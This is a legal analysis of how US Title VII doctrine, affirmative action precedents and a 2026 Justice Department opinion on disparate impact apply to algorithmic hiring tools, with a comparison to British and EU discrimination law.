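One provision of Title VII is much more specific. In the 1980s, the U.S. Department of Labor encouraged employers to use its General Aptitude Test Battery and ranked people only against others of their own race. In Bent's example, a raw score of 300 might put a white candidate in the 45th percentile and a Black candidate in the 83rd. Employers received referrals based on these percentiles. This practice, known as race-norming, became one of the main controversies in the debate over the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

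Congress's score-adjustment ban prohibits employers from adjusting the scores of "employment related tests", using different cutoffs for them or otherwise altering their results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. According to Bent, a federal appeals court has treated adding ten points to every Black candidate's score as a violation. Another appeals court held that a city broke the law by separating civil service exam scores by race and sex. Courts have been more lenient about physical fitness tests, and one upheld a requirement of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women.

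If a screening tool counts as a test, the ban plainly forbids added points and separate cutoffs, which Lipton and colleagues found to be the most accurate way to equalise selection rates. It probably also forbids many models that take race or sex as an input. Bent compares such models to a city that weights a written exam at 75% for white candidates and 25% for everyone else. He considers this weighting unlawful even if the city has good evidence that the exam predicts performance better for white candidates.

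The ban still allows an employer to audit a tool, because an audit does not alter any scores. Choosing among models before anyone applies should also be safe, since every applicant gets a score from the chosen model. The same reasoning supports training-only methods, which apply one formula and one cutoff to everybody. However, an employer that rebuilt its model after seeing the scores, in order to change which groups passed, might have "otherwise altered" the results.

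It is unclear whether a screening algorithm is a test. Bent argues that it is not, because Congress used the broader term "employment practice" elsewhere in the same statute and the debates in 1991 were about ability tests. On his view, the ban would not even apply to an employer that required a high school grade average of 3.0 from white applicants and 2.75 from minority applicants, because a grade average is not a test. Kim thinks an algorithm based on information such as résumés might fall outside the ban for a similar reason.

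The argument from the wording is stronger than the argument from history. In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court applied Title VII to gay and transgender workers, although few people in 1964 would have expected it to. A court could likewise apply the 1991 ban to software that Congress never imagined, if the wording covers it. Many hiring products ask applicants to answer questions or play games and then score their responses. It would be hard to argue that these products are not tests, but easier to argue that a model that scores only résumés is not one.

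Even where the ban doesn't apply, an employer must still comply with the general prohibition on disparate treatment, which would make separate cutoffs by race very hard to defend. The ban matters most to an employer with an affirmative action plan. Bent reads the cases as forbidding score adjustments even under an otherwise valid plan, so the plan would not be a defence if the tool is a test.

### Neutral tools chosen for their effect on groups

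Suppose an employer avoids all these difficulties by retraining its model before launch, giving identical files identical scores and using one cutoff. But it chose this model because the previous version selected too few people from group B. If a rejected applicant from group A would have done better under the previous version, did the employer reject that person "because of" race?

The Supreme Court explained what counts as a discriminatory purpose in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave military veterans an absolute preference for many state jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. The Court upheld the preference even though legislators knew it would hurt women. It held that a government acts with a discriminatory purpose only if it chooses a policy at least partly "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

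Both sides can cite *Feeney*. An employer that changes its model to select more people from group B knows that group A will lose places, since the number of interviews is fixed. If its purpose is to help B, it seems to act in spite of A's loss rather than because of it. A critic can answer that when places are fixed, giving more to one group is the same act as giving fewer to the other.

The employer's choice of measure can strengthen the critic's case. If the tool selects 30 people from A and 18 from B, it can satisfy the four-fifths rule by selecting six more people from B, or by selecting eight fewer from A and nobody extra from B. An employer that aims only at the ratio therefore counts a loss for A as progress. Removing a biased rating avoids this problem, because the employer's aim would be the same whichever group gained.

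*Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* raised the issue in school admissions. In 2020, the board dropped the entrance exam at a selective public high school in Virginia and reserved places for the top students at each middle school. Evaluators did not know applicants' race. Asian American students' share of offers fell from about 73% to about 54%. Parents sued, arguing that the board had chosen the neutral rules to change the school's racial makeup.

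A federal appeals court ruled for the board in 2023, partly because Asian American applicants still received offers at a higher rate than applicants overall. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the decision in place but did not make it a national rule. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented. He objected that the appeals court's reasoning would let a government deliberately reduce a successful group's share as long as the group still did comparatively well.

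In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel took a position much closer to Alito's. It wrote that even neutral actions, "when motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance", are intentional discrimination against the group whose share falls. It cited his dissent and a 2026 voting-rights decision, *Louisiana v. Callais*. Under this position, an employer would break the law if it chose a neutral hiring model to change the racial balance of the people it interviews.

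Kim, writing before that opinion, replies that the Supreme Court has objected to classifying individuals by race, but not to every policy adopted with race in mind. She cites Justice Kennedy, who wrote in 2007 that school boards could choose sites for new schools and draw attendance zones with racial diversity in mind. She also cites Justice Scalia, a firm opponent of racial preferences. In 1989 he wrote that a state could help undo past discrimination by preferring small or new businesses, even if this had a racially disproportionate effect.

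Scalia's example is particularly awkward for the Office of Legal Counsel, which relies on him heavily elsewhere in its opinion. The Office accepts that when an employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less racial impact, the refusal can be strong evidence of intentional discrimination. But if the employer adopts the alternative because it has less impact, a rejected applicant could argue that the employer's purpose was to alter the racial balance. The employer would then face the hiring paradox even under the Office's much narrower version of disparate impact.

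We can avoid this result by distinguishing between removing an unnecessary barrier and pursuing a particular balance. An employer that drops club membership from its model because membership does not predict ability has a reason that does not depend on who benefits, even if it discovered the problem through a racial audit. An employer that tries a thousand equally accurate models and keeps the one with the best ratio has no such reason. Kim would probably defend many choices of the second kind too, but those are the most vulnerable to the Office's argument.

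None of these cases settles the question for a private employer's algorithm. *Feeney* and *Coalition for TJ* applied the Constitution, which restricts governments and not private companies, although courts might reason similarly under Title VII. *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), decided after Kim's article, ended most use of race in university admissions, but it concerned universities that considered individual applicants' race. In *Ames* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Title VII protects majority and minority groups equally. A white or male applicant can therefore bring this claim on the same terms as anyone else, but the Court did not decide whether choosing a neutral model for its effect on groups is discrimination.

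Many employers will have mixed reasons for removing an input. For example, an employer might investigate a disparity found in an audit and discover an input that is both unreliable and harmful to one group. If wanting to reduce the disparity is a discriminatory motive, the motivating-factor rule could make the employer liable even though the input's unreliability was also a sound reason to remove it. If wanting to reduce the disparity is lawful, as Kim argues, the applicant has no disparate treatment claim.

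## Affirmative action plans as a defence

Bent considers a voluntary affirmative action plan the most promising defence for an employer that has to justify a race- or sex-aware constraint in its algorithm. The Supreme Court approved such plans under Title VII in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). It has never overruled either case, although the surrounding law has changed a great deal.

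### Weber and Johnson

Until 1974, Kaiser Aluminum hired only experienced craftworkers for its plant in Gramercy, Louisiana. Craft unions had long excluded Black workers, so few had that experience. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Weber* that 5 of the plant's 273 skilled craftworkers were Black, in an area where the workforce was about 39% Black. Kaiser and the steelworkers' union agreed to train the plant's production workers for craft jobs instead. They chose trainees by seniority but reserved at least half the places for Black workers until the share of Black craftworkers came close to their share of the local workforce. The first year's trainees were seven Black workers and six white ones. Brian Weber, a white worker with more seniority than any of the seven, did not get a place and sued.

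Weber argued that Title VII forbids discrimination because of race and that Kaiser had discriminated against him because of race. The Court conceded that this literal reading was "not without force" but upheld the plan by five votes to two. It reasoned that Congress had passed the law mainly to open jobs to Black workers. It also reasoned that if Congress had meant to forbid voluntary preferences, it could have written that nothing in Title VII shall "require or permit" an employer to give preferences because of a racial imbalance, but it wrote only "require".

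*Johnson* concerned a promotion in Santa Clara County, California. In 1979 the county's transportation agency advertised for a road dispatcher, a skilled craft job. None of its 238 skilled craftworkers was a woman. Seven applicants scored above the pass mark of 70 in an interview, including Paul Johnson with 75 and Diane Joyce with 73. A second panel, one of whose members had called Joyce a "rebel-rousing, skirt-wearing person", recommended Johnson. The agency's director, who could choose any of the seven, chose Joyce after considering qualifications, scores, experience and the agency's affirmative action plan. He testified that he did not think the two-point difference significant.

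The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the promotion by six votes to three. Together the two cases set these conditions for a valid plan:

- The plan responds to a "manifest imbalance" in a traditionally segregated job category.
- It does not "unnecessarily trammel" other people's rights or bar them absolutely from advancing. Johnson kept his job, salary and seniority, and had never been entitled to the promotion.
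- It aims to attain a balanced workforce, not to maintain one. A plan that reserves a specific number of places may also need an explicit assurance that it is temporary.

The word "defence" slightly overstates what the employer has to do. Once a plaintiff shows that the employer took race or sex into account, the employer can point to its plan, and the plaintiff must then prove the plan invalid. The employer does not have to show that it ever discriminated. The Court explained that a profit-seeking company would be unlikely to adopt a plan if it first had to compile evidence for a lawsuit against itself. Not having to produce this evidence is a major advantage for employers over the strong-basis standard of *Ricci*.

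### What imbalance the employer must show

Bent argues that a constraint inside an algorithm can be an affirmative action plan, a term the Supreme Court has never defined, if the employer adopts it before selection begins. He reasons that a constraint on selection rates is a more mathematical version of the hiring goals in *Weber* and *Johnson*. He thinks Amazon could have met the first condition for technology jobs, which men have historically dominated.

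Many employers caught in the hiring paradox could not use this defence. It depends on who already works in the job, while the paradox concerns the rates at which a tool selects applicants. A company with a well-balanced workforce that buys a badly biased tool would therefore have no imbalance to correct. The recruiters in the club example fail the four-fifths rule, but group B makes up 18 of their 48 hires, or 37.5%, compared with half of the applicants. The Court set no minimum imbalance, but the imbalances behind the plans it upheld were much larger, at about 2% against 39% at Kaiser and none against 36% in Santa Clara. Group B would also need to have been historically excluded from this kind of job.

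Bent wants courts to close this gap. He would let an employer correct an algorithm before launch if the uncorrected version would probably cause a disparity large enough to start a disparate-impact case, whether or not the employer could win it. He relies partly on the EEOC's affirmative action guidelines, which allowed employers to respond to "potential adverse impact" from "contemplated practices". Those guidelines no longer exist. Bent also cites the law professor Roberto Corrada, who reads the remarks in *Ricci* about designing fair tests as leaving room for such corrections. That reading is plausible, but a court would have to extend *Weber* and *Johnson* to adopt it, while the current enforcement agencies want to narrow those decisions.

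The employer must also compare its workforce with the right group. The Court used the local labour market for jobs that need no special skill, but required a comparison with people who have the relevant qualifications for skilled jobs. Suppose women are 47% of local workers but 20% of local engineers. A company whose engineers are 18% women has almost no imbalance, and a constraint that pushed its new hires towards 47% would be what the Court in *Johnson* called "blind hiring by the numbers". Santa Clara's long-term goal was about 36% women in craft jobs, but its first annual goal, set in 1982, was three women for 55 expected openings.

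### Whether a fixed weight is one factor among many

The Court approved Santa Clara's plan partly because sex was only one of several factors the director considered. Bent thinks an algorithm easily satisfies this condition, since race would be one component of the model and would not exclude anyone automatically. But one component of a model can matter a little or a lot. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 20 interviews, and the scores in each group are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The employer adds a fixed number of points to every woman's score and interviews the top 20.

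| Points added | Men interviewed | Women interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 |

These figures are averages. Sex is one input in every row, but in the last row it is an absolute bar to men. Whether a fixed weight is acceptable therefore depends on how large it is relative to the spread of scores near the cutoff.

There is a reasonable case for allowing a small weight under *Johnson*. Adding three points to Joyce's score would have put her ahead of Johnson, while a man with 77 would still have beaten her. It would not matter that the three points decided the result, because the Supreme Court upheld Joyce's promotion even though the trial court had found that her sex was the determining factor.

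A fixed weight is hard to reconcile with the "flexible, case-by-case approach" that the Court praised. Santa Clara's director could have decided that a two-point gap mattered for one vacancy and not for another, and supporters of score ranges also rely on this discretion. A formula gives every woman the same three points, including those who faced no disadvantage. But the Court upheld Kaiser's reservation of half the training places, which was much more rigid than a three-point bonus. An algorithm is also easier to check than a manager. Bent's test of rerunning the software without the constraint would show how many interviews the weight changed, whereas nobody could measure how much Joyce's sex influenced the director.

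An employer could come closer to the plan upheld in *Johnson* by having the algorithm identify all qualified candidates and a recruiter consider the employer's plan when choosing among them. This restores the flexibility, but also the human judgment that many employers bought the software to avoid. It may still be the better design because, on Bent's reading, a valid plan does not excuse violating the ban on adjusting scores.

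### When the correction must end

Santa Clara's plan had no end date. The Court accepted this because the plan reserved no places and repeatedly described its aim as attaining a balanced workforce. Bent concludes that most algorithmic constraints would not need an explicit end date either, except perhaps one that requires equal selection rates. He recommends that employers keep checking whether a constraint is still necessary.

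This condition is hard to apply to an algorithm. Suppose the employer in the club example corrects its tool, hires equal numbers from both groups and eventually balances its workforce. The imbalance that justified the correction has gone, so the correction should end. But if the employer switches it off, the old model will favour club members again and the imbalance will return. Keeping the correction would prevent this, but would start to look like maintaining a balance.

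Bent responds that the plan should aim for fair results from the selection process, not a fixed share of the workforce. The employer would periodically test the model without the constraint and drop the constraint once the disparity disappeared. This is sensible, but it replaces the Court's measure of success with a different one and could keep the constraint in place for as long as the model learns from biased records. An employer would have a stronger defence if its plan included a date for replacing those records or the model itself.

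### What has weakened the defence

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) indirectly weakened *Johnson*, in which the Court had compared Santa Clara's plan to Harvard's admissions policy. Justice Powell had praised that policy in 1978 for treating race as a "plus" in an applicant's file. The 2023 decision ended the policy, so an employer that defends a racial "plus" in its algorithm can no longer cite Harvard as a lawful example.

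However, the decision concerned the Constitution and Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money, and did not apply to employers. *Johnson* expressly held that Title VII leaves employers more room than the Constitution does. In 2023 the EEOC said that the decision does "not address employer efforts to encourage diverse and inclusive workforces", a statement quoted in a Colorado attorney general's opinion that Ezel's *CO No. 23-02* summarises. The statement fits programmes such as outreach and mentoring better than it fits a preference in selection. But Justice Gorsuch's concurrence, quoted in Washington Examiner's *When DEI inclusion becomes illegal*, describes both Title VI and Title VII as "a categorical rule of individual equality, without regard to race". If a majority of the Court adopts that reading, little of *Weber* will remain good law.

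*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) concerned the standard of proof. Vedder's *Third Circuit Eliminates New Jersey's Background Circumstances Rule for Reverse Discrimination Claims* describes how Ames, a heterosexual woman, lost a promotion to a gay woman and later her existing job to a gay man. Some federal courts had required plaintiffs from majority groups to show that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this extra requirement.

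For a group-aware algorithm, the reasoning in *Ames* may matter more than the change in the standard of proof, since Bent already thought that a rejected applicant could easily make an initial case. In *Weber*, the Court departed from the statute's literal meaning because the statute's purpose was to help Black workers, whereas in *Ames* it relied on the text, which protects every individual alike. *Ames* did not concern affirmative action plans, so it does not overrule *Weber*, but it suggests how the present Court would approach a case about them.

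An employer that cites diversity without a proper affirmative action plan may have to defend its decision at trial, as *Massey v. Borough of Bergenfield* shows. In 2019 the council of Bergenfield, New Jersey, passed over Christopher Massey, the white deputy police chief, and chose Mustafa Rabboh, an Arab Muslim captain, as chief. The council members conceded that they had considered Rabboh's race and religion. Judge Bove (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that Massey was entitled to a trial. He held that a bare preference for diversity is not a legitimate reason for an employment decision, and that it was "beside the point" that race and religion were not the only factors.

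That last remark can be reconciled with *Johnson* because Santa Clara had a valid plan, and Bove accepted that a valid plan counts as nondiscriminatory. Such a plan must state a finding of imbalance and the basis for it, set a goal and give standards for reaching it. Bergenfield's equal opportunity policy lacked these elements, and the borough had no evidence that the council had followed the policy when it voted. The case arose under New Jersey law and the Constitution, so it is not a ruling on Title VII. Still, an employer that switches on a vendor's "fairness" setting and writes nothing down would, like Bergenfield, have no valid plan to rely on.

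On 29 June 2026 the EEOC voted to withdraw its affirmative action guidelines and the related part of its compliance manual. It announced the decision the next day, citing the principle that Title VII gives every individual the same protections (EEOC, 2026). Under the old guidelines, an employer that had a written, dated plan and followed the guidelines in good faith had a statutory defence if someone challenged the plan. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, explains that the defence still covers actions taken before the withdrawal but not later ones.

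The practical loss may be small, since the commission said it had found no court decision protecting an employer under the guidelines. It also declined to say whether *Weber* and *Johnson* remain good law and left that question to the Justice Department. The department already maintained that newer Supreme Court cases had diverged from them, the law firm Venable (2026) reported in January.

### What an employer risks now

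*Weber* and *Johnson* still bind the lower courts. In *Shea v. Kerry* (2015), a federal appeals court held that *Ricci* had not implicitly overruled them, and Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) notes that only the Supreme Court can decide whether they remain good law. An employer with a stark imbalance, a modest preference and a carefully written plan therefore has a real defence today. A public employer faces a harder test under the Constitution. In *Massey*, Bove wrote that a government using racial classifications to correct an imbalance must show that earlier intentional discrimination caused it.

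The federal government is now more likely to attack such a plan than to approve it. Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update (February 2, 2026)* describes a Justice Department lawsuit against a state over affirmative action in hiring, which seeks a permanent injunction and relief for the people disadvantaged by it. In its *DEI Task Force Update (June 8, 2026)*, the firm reads the EEOC's new enforcement plan as foreshadowing an effort to overturn *Weber* and *Johnson*. An employer might win in the lower courts and then have to defend its plan in the Supreme Court, if the government uses the case to challenge those precedents.

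An employer that relies on a plan also admits that race or sex played a part in the selection. Bergenfield's similar admission established much of what Massey had to prove. If the Supreme Court overruled *Weber* and *Johnson* while a case was pending, the employer would probably lose its justification but would still have made the admission. The EEOC guidelines gave employers some protection against this, because Title VII protects good-faith reliance on the commission's written interpretations even if a court later finds them wrong.

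An algorithm makes this risk larger because there are more possible claimants. One man lost a promotion under Santa Clara's plan, but a constraint in a screening tool can change thousands of decisions in a year, and the employer's own records would show which ones. An employer that can trace its disparity to a faulty input, such as a biased rating, would therefore do better to remove the input than to offset its effect with a preference.

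## Does the disparate-impact rule itself push employers to discriminate?

Employers consider group-based corrections partly because an unequal result can get them sued. Some lawyers conclude that the hiring paradox is real and that disparate-impact liability causes it. They argue that an employer that could safely ignore unequal results would have no legal reason to consider race or sex.

The Justice Department has made the fullest case for this view. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as her agency interpreted them. On 9 June the Office of Legal Counsel answered that they were not. Its argument has four steps:

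1. Nearly every job requirement or hiring method has a disparate impact on some protected group.
2. Employers that can be sued over a disparate impact will make decisions based on race to avoid it.
3. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and also to press others to do so.
4. Title VII should therefore impose disparate-impact liability only on practices that suggest intentional discrimination.

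The Office would keep disparate-impact claims, but only as a way to find hidden discrimination. It takes this idea from Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined. Scalia suggested that disparate impact might be constitutional as "an evidentiary tool" that helps "smoke out" intentional discrimination. He also warned that the Court would eventually have to decide whether the rule was compatible with equal protection.

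On 1 July a group of former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply. According to Husch Blackwell, they called the opinion "legally flawed" and warned that it could mislead employers. *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026), published that month by the National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, made a similar case.

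### How common a disparate impact is

If "disparate impact" means any difference in selection rates, the first premise is true even of a lottery. Suppose an employer draws lots among 50 applicants from each of two groups, giving everyone a 10% chance. The results will fail the four-fifths rule about 69% of the time. Most of these gaps will involve only a few people, and the Uniform Guidelines allow employers to discount them. Larger samples don't remove the problem entirely, because an employer that makes ten independent comparisons of a fair tool has a 40% chance of finding at least one gap that is statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

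A disparity is only the first step in a lawsuit, however, because, as the National Women's Law Center points out, the law forbids unjustified practices, not disparities as such. The first premise therefore shows that many employers could face questions about their hiring methods, but not that many would lose.

### Whether the rule leads employers to use race

The second premise is a claim about how employers behave, but the Office supports it with judicial opinions and legal scholarship rather than data. Its main example is New Haven, which discarded its promotion exams because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The former EEOC leaders object that the Office cites no evidence that the established rule pushes employers to make race-based decisions.

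New Haven shows that the pressure can be real, but the city acted about five years before the Supreme Court ruled against it. An employer that did the same today without a strong basis in evidence would be liable for disparate treatment, so the law now discourages the response that the Office fears. The former leaders therefore criticise the Office for relying on Scalia's concurrence and ignoring how the majority in *Ricci* reconciled the two parts of Title VII. That criticism is fair with respect to the statute, but the majority expressly left the constitutional question open, as the Office points out.

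The Labor Department's race-norming in the 1980s is better evidence for the Office's position. It let employers use the department's aptitude test without selecting far fewer Black and Hispanic workers, so concern about disparate impact led directly to race-based scoring. But the 1991 act that wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII also banned race-norming, so Congress evidently thought it could keep the liability and forbid the most obvious misuse.

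A quota also protects an employer less than the Office suggests. Under *Connecticut v. Teal*, people rejected at one stage can sue even if the final group of hires is balanced. An employer could balance every stage, but it would risk breaking the score-adjustment ban. It would be safer to drop the practice that causes the disparity, validate it or find a better one. The National Women's Law Center gives the example of credit checks for jobs that have nothing to do with credit. Dropping them helps every capable applicant with an unpaid student loan, of any race, and the employer does not need to know anyone's race.

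Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman argued in *The Q-Word as Red Herring* (1996) that employment discrimination law as a whole does not encourage hiring quotas. Each additional worker hired from a protected group might later sue over being fired, which offsets the incentive to hire by quota. This is an argument about incentives and does not measure what employers do.

The federal government's withdrawal from disparate-impact enforcement in 2025 could provide a test. If the Office is right, employers that feared federal cases should have used fewer racial preferences afterwards. But private suits continued, and other policies changed at the same time, including through the government's attack on diversity programmes. The EEOC has also proposed to stop collecting the annual workforce reports that researchers would need. For now, the second premise is plausible for some employers but unproven in general.

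### Whether the Constitution forbids the pressure

Nearly all lawyers would agree that the government cannot require a private company to discriminate by race. It is less clear whether disparate-impact liability amounts to such a requirement. The Office relies on two Supreme Court decisions from outside employment law.

*Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) began when a Dallas non-profit accused a state agency of concentrating tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black neighbourhoods. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. It also warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions and could lead defendants to adopt quotas. The Office treats this warning as the reason for its limits.

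But the Court wrote that disparate-impact liability "has always been properly limited" in ways that avoid those questions. The Office quotes these words as a requirement, although the Court was describing limits it thought the law already had. The Court then held that disparate-impact claims could be brought. *Inclusive Communities* therefore supports careful limits on liability more than it supports the idea that the established reading of Title VII is unconstitutional.

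The Office's other main source, *Louisiana v. Callais*, is more recent and more helpful to it. Louisiana had drawn a second congressional district with a Black majority to comply with section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. Section 2 had long barred some voting rules because of their results. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting*, a map now violates the section only if the evidence supports "a strong inference" of intentional discrimination. The Office wants courts to narrow Title VII in the same way.

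The former EEOC leaders answer that *Callais* arose from intentional, race-based redistricting and provides no basis for narrowing employment law. The difference in remedies strengthens their answer, because a state has to consider where Black voters live to add a majority-Black district, while an employer can drop a needless diploma requirement without considering anyone's race. A finding of disparate impact therefore does not automatically force an employer to consider race, the kind of compulsion that troubled the Court in *Callais*.

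Even so, the Court narrowed a results-based test that had stood for decades, and it could do so again. The Office's opinion may be a better guide to future law than to current law. It is a less reliable guide for sex, because courts apply a less demanding constitutional test to sex classifications than to racial ones, and the Office's argument is mostly about race.

### What the text of Title VII allows

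A court can read a statute narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem only if the words permit that reading. The Office starts with Title VII's ban on discriminating "because of" race, which it reads as requiring a motive. The former leaders point to another part of the 1964 text, which forbids practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. That clause also contains the words "because of", so it does not by itself settle whether the law requires a motive.

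The 1991 amendments are harder for the Office to explain. They make an employer liable for a practice that "causes a disparate impact" unless the employer proves a justification, and they do not require the applicant to prove intent. Congress also stated that it meant to codify the concept of business necessity from *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*, the 1989 case that had weakened the rule. The Office relies on *Wards Cove* for its strict version of an alternative practice, but under Title VII that concept follows the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. A 1988 opinion gives the Office some earlier support, but only four justices joined that part of it.

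A more basic difficulty is that the Office's view that aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are presumptively job-related is hard to reconcile with *Griggs* itself. Duke Power required both. The company thought they would improve the general quality of its workforce, which is at least a rational aim, but the Court ruled against it because neither had a demonstrated connection to job performance.

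The Office replies that Duke Power had probably meant to discriminate. The timing of its tests is suspicious, but the Court accepted the finding of no discriminatory intent. The Court also compared the requirements to Aesop's fable in which a stork and a fox are offered milk in a vessel that only one of them can drink from. The Office thinks the fable is about malice, because whoever offered the milk knew that one animal could not drink it. Sethi (2025), in *The Trump Administration's War on 'DEI' Will Enable AI-Powered Job Discrimination*, quotes the Court's own lesson that the vessel must "be one all seekers can use", which is a condition about the vessel and not about anyone's motive.

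### What the limits would mean for a group-blind algorithm

The Office proposes a low bar for business necessity, strict proof of causation and a requirement that any alternative work equally well. The table applies these limits to the club tool, which preferred club members because biased recruiters had hired mostly from the group that joined the club.

| Question | Established reading | The Office's reading | Result for the club tool on the Office's reading |
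|---|---|---|---|
| What caused the disparity? | The applicant must prove that a particular practice did, or the whole process if its parts cannot be separated | The applicant must identify the specific practice and give supporting facts from the start | Hard to show without the employer's data, easy with it |
| Does the employer have a justification? | The employer must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | The practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose | The employer might win by arguing that club members work well in teams |
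| Is there an alternative? | The applicant must show one that serves the employer's purpose with less impact | The alternative must be equally effective, including in cost, and reasonable doubt favours the employer | A lottery would select equally able workers, but the employer could dispute this |

The Office's low bar for justification would change the most. Under the established reading, an employer with the club tool has a poor defence because membership does not predict ability. The Office would impose liability only where a practice has "no plausible job-relatedness", so a plausible but untested claim about teamwork might be enough. The employer could also say that the tool cheaply reproduces the judgment of experienced recruiters. A developer can usually think of some reason why an input might matter.

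The causation requirement would hurt applicants mainly early in a case, when they do not know how the tool works. The Office does not discuss the 1991 provision that lets a court treat inseparable parts of a process as one practice. That provision is still in the statute and could help someone challenge an opaque model.

Applicants would find it easier to show an equally effective alternative to an algorithm than to a traditional test, because a developer can often build several models that are equally accurate but select different people. The Office treats an employer's refusal of such an alternative as a sign of intentional discrimination, so an applicant who found one could win even if the employer's tool had a rational justification. But a model with 79% accuracy would probably not count as an alternative to one with 80%. The rule would also give employers a reason not to look for alternatives,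 because it is hard to accuse an employer of refusing a better model it never built.

The former EEOC leaders are particularly worried about this loss of scrutiny. They describe disparate-impact protection as "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated tools for unjustified barriers, and say the opinion would give employers wide latitude to use untested tools. This could affect many employers. Sethi reports that Burrows testified, as EEOC chair, that 83% of employers, including 99% of Fortune 500 companies, automated some part of hiring.

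Intentional discrimination would remain unlawful without the disparate-impact rule. The EEOC settled with iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An investigator can prove that kind of discrimination by reading the program's rules. Harm from a group-blind model usually doesn't come from such a rule, so a test for intent is likely to miss it.

The Office has a stronger case against the existing validation rules. It counts 34 pieces of information that are essential under the Uniform Guidelines when an employer reports that a test predicts performance, and 19 or 25 for other kinds of validation. A small company could reasonably find this overwhelming, but an agency could simplify the paperwork and still require evidence that the tool works.

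The Office does not apply the opinion's limits to age discrimination, because the Constitution treats age differently from race, so they do not affect the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday*. It also says that disparate-impact law protects white and male applicants on the same terms as everyone else. If a language model favours Black or female candidates, as several audits found, the people it disadvantages could bring a claim too.

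### Who has to follow the opinion

Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says that the opinion binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, while the National Women's Law Center says that it affects executive agencies that enforce the relevant laws. Executive agencies customarily follow the Office's legal opinions, so the Justice Department is also unlikely to bring a case that contradicts the opinion. The difference hardly matters to a private employer, because nobody suggests that courts must agree with the Office. In March 2026, a federal court in California rejected the Office's reading of the statute on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding.

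Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche nevertheless presented the opinion as a practical change. In the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, he said it "will now allow businesses to hire based on performance". Businesses could already do that if they could show, when challenged, that their hiring criteria were connected to performance. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that labour economists and lawyers advised employers to keep monitoring their selection tools, because applicants and states can still sue.

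The opinion has had more effect on federal agencies. The Office criticised the EEOC's advice on background checks, and in October the commission withdrew its 2012 guidance on criminal records. The EEOC said employers could keep lawful practices they had adopted because of that guidance. New Jersey, by contrast, has adopted disparate-impact rules that expressly cover automated decision-making tools, according to the law firm Clark Hill. But if the Supreme Court accepted the Office's constitutional argument, employers could also use it against such state rules, because the Equal Protection Clause binds the states.

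### British and European law

Britain and the European Union also forbid both disparate treatment, which they call "direct discrimination", and disparate impact, which they call "indirect discrimination". Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, an employer can justify a practice with an unequal effect only as "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". EU law similarly requires the means to be appropriate and necessary. Both standards are stricter than the Office's "rational, convenient, or helpful".

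The UK Home Office required employees to pass a general skills test before they could be promoted. Candidates from ethnic minorities passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference. They had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves, and the employer could then try to justify the test. An applicant rejected by an opaque algorithm, such as a neural network, could use the same reasoning.

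In Britain, a narrow exception called positive action lets an employer that wants to correct a disparity use a protected characteristic to choose between equally qualified candidates. The employer must reasonably think that a group is disadvantaged or underrepresented, must act proportionately, and may not have a policy of always preferring that group. Cheshire Police treated 127 candidates as equally qualified because they had all passed an interview, and then gave preference to underrepresented groups. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled against the force, finding that the candidates were not equally qualified.

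The EU's Court of Justice has made a similar distinction. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule in the German city of Bremen that automatically preferred equally qualified women where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a university post to a less qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex.

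These rules would leave little room for a group-aware score. An algorithm that added three points to every woman's score would select some women over better-scoring men without considering anyone individually. An American employer with a valid affirmative action plan might defend a small bonus under *Johnson*, but a British or European employer probably could not. An algorithm that used sex only to break exact ties would usually have a tiny effect. For example, if 100 men and 100 women have scores spread evenly from 1 to 100, the only tie that matters is the one for the last interview.

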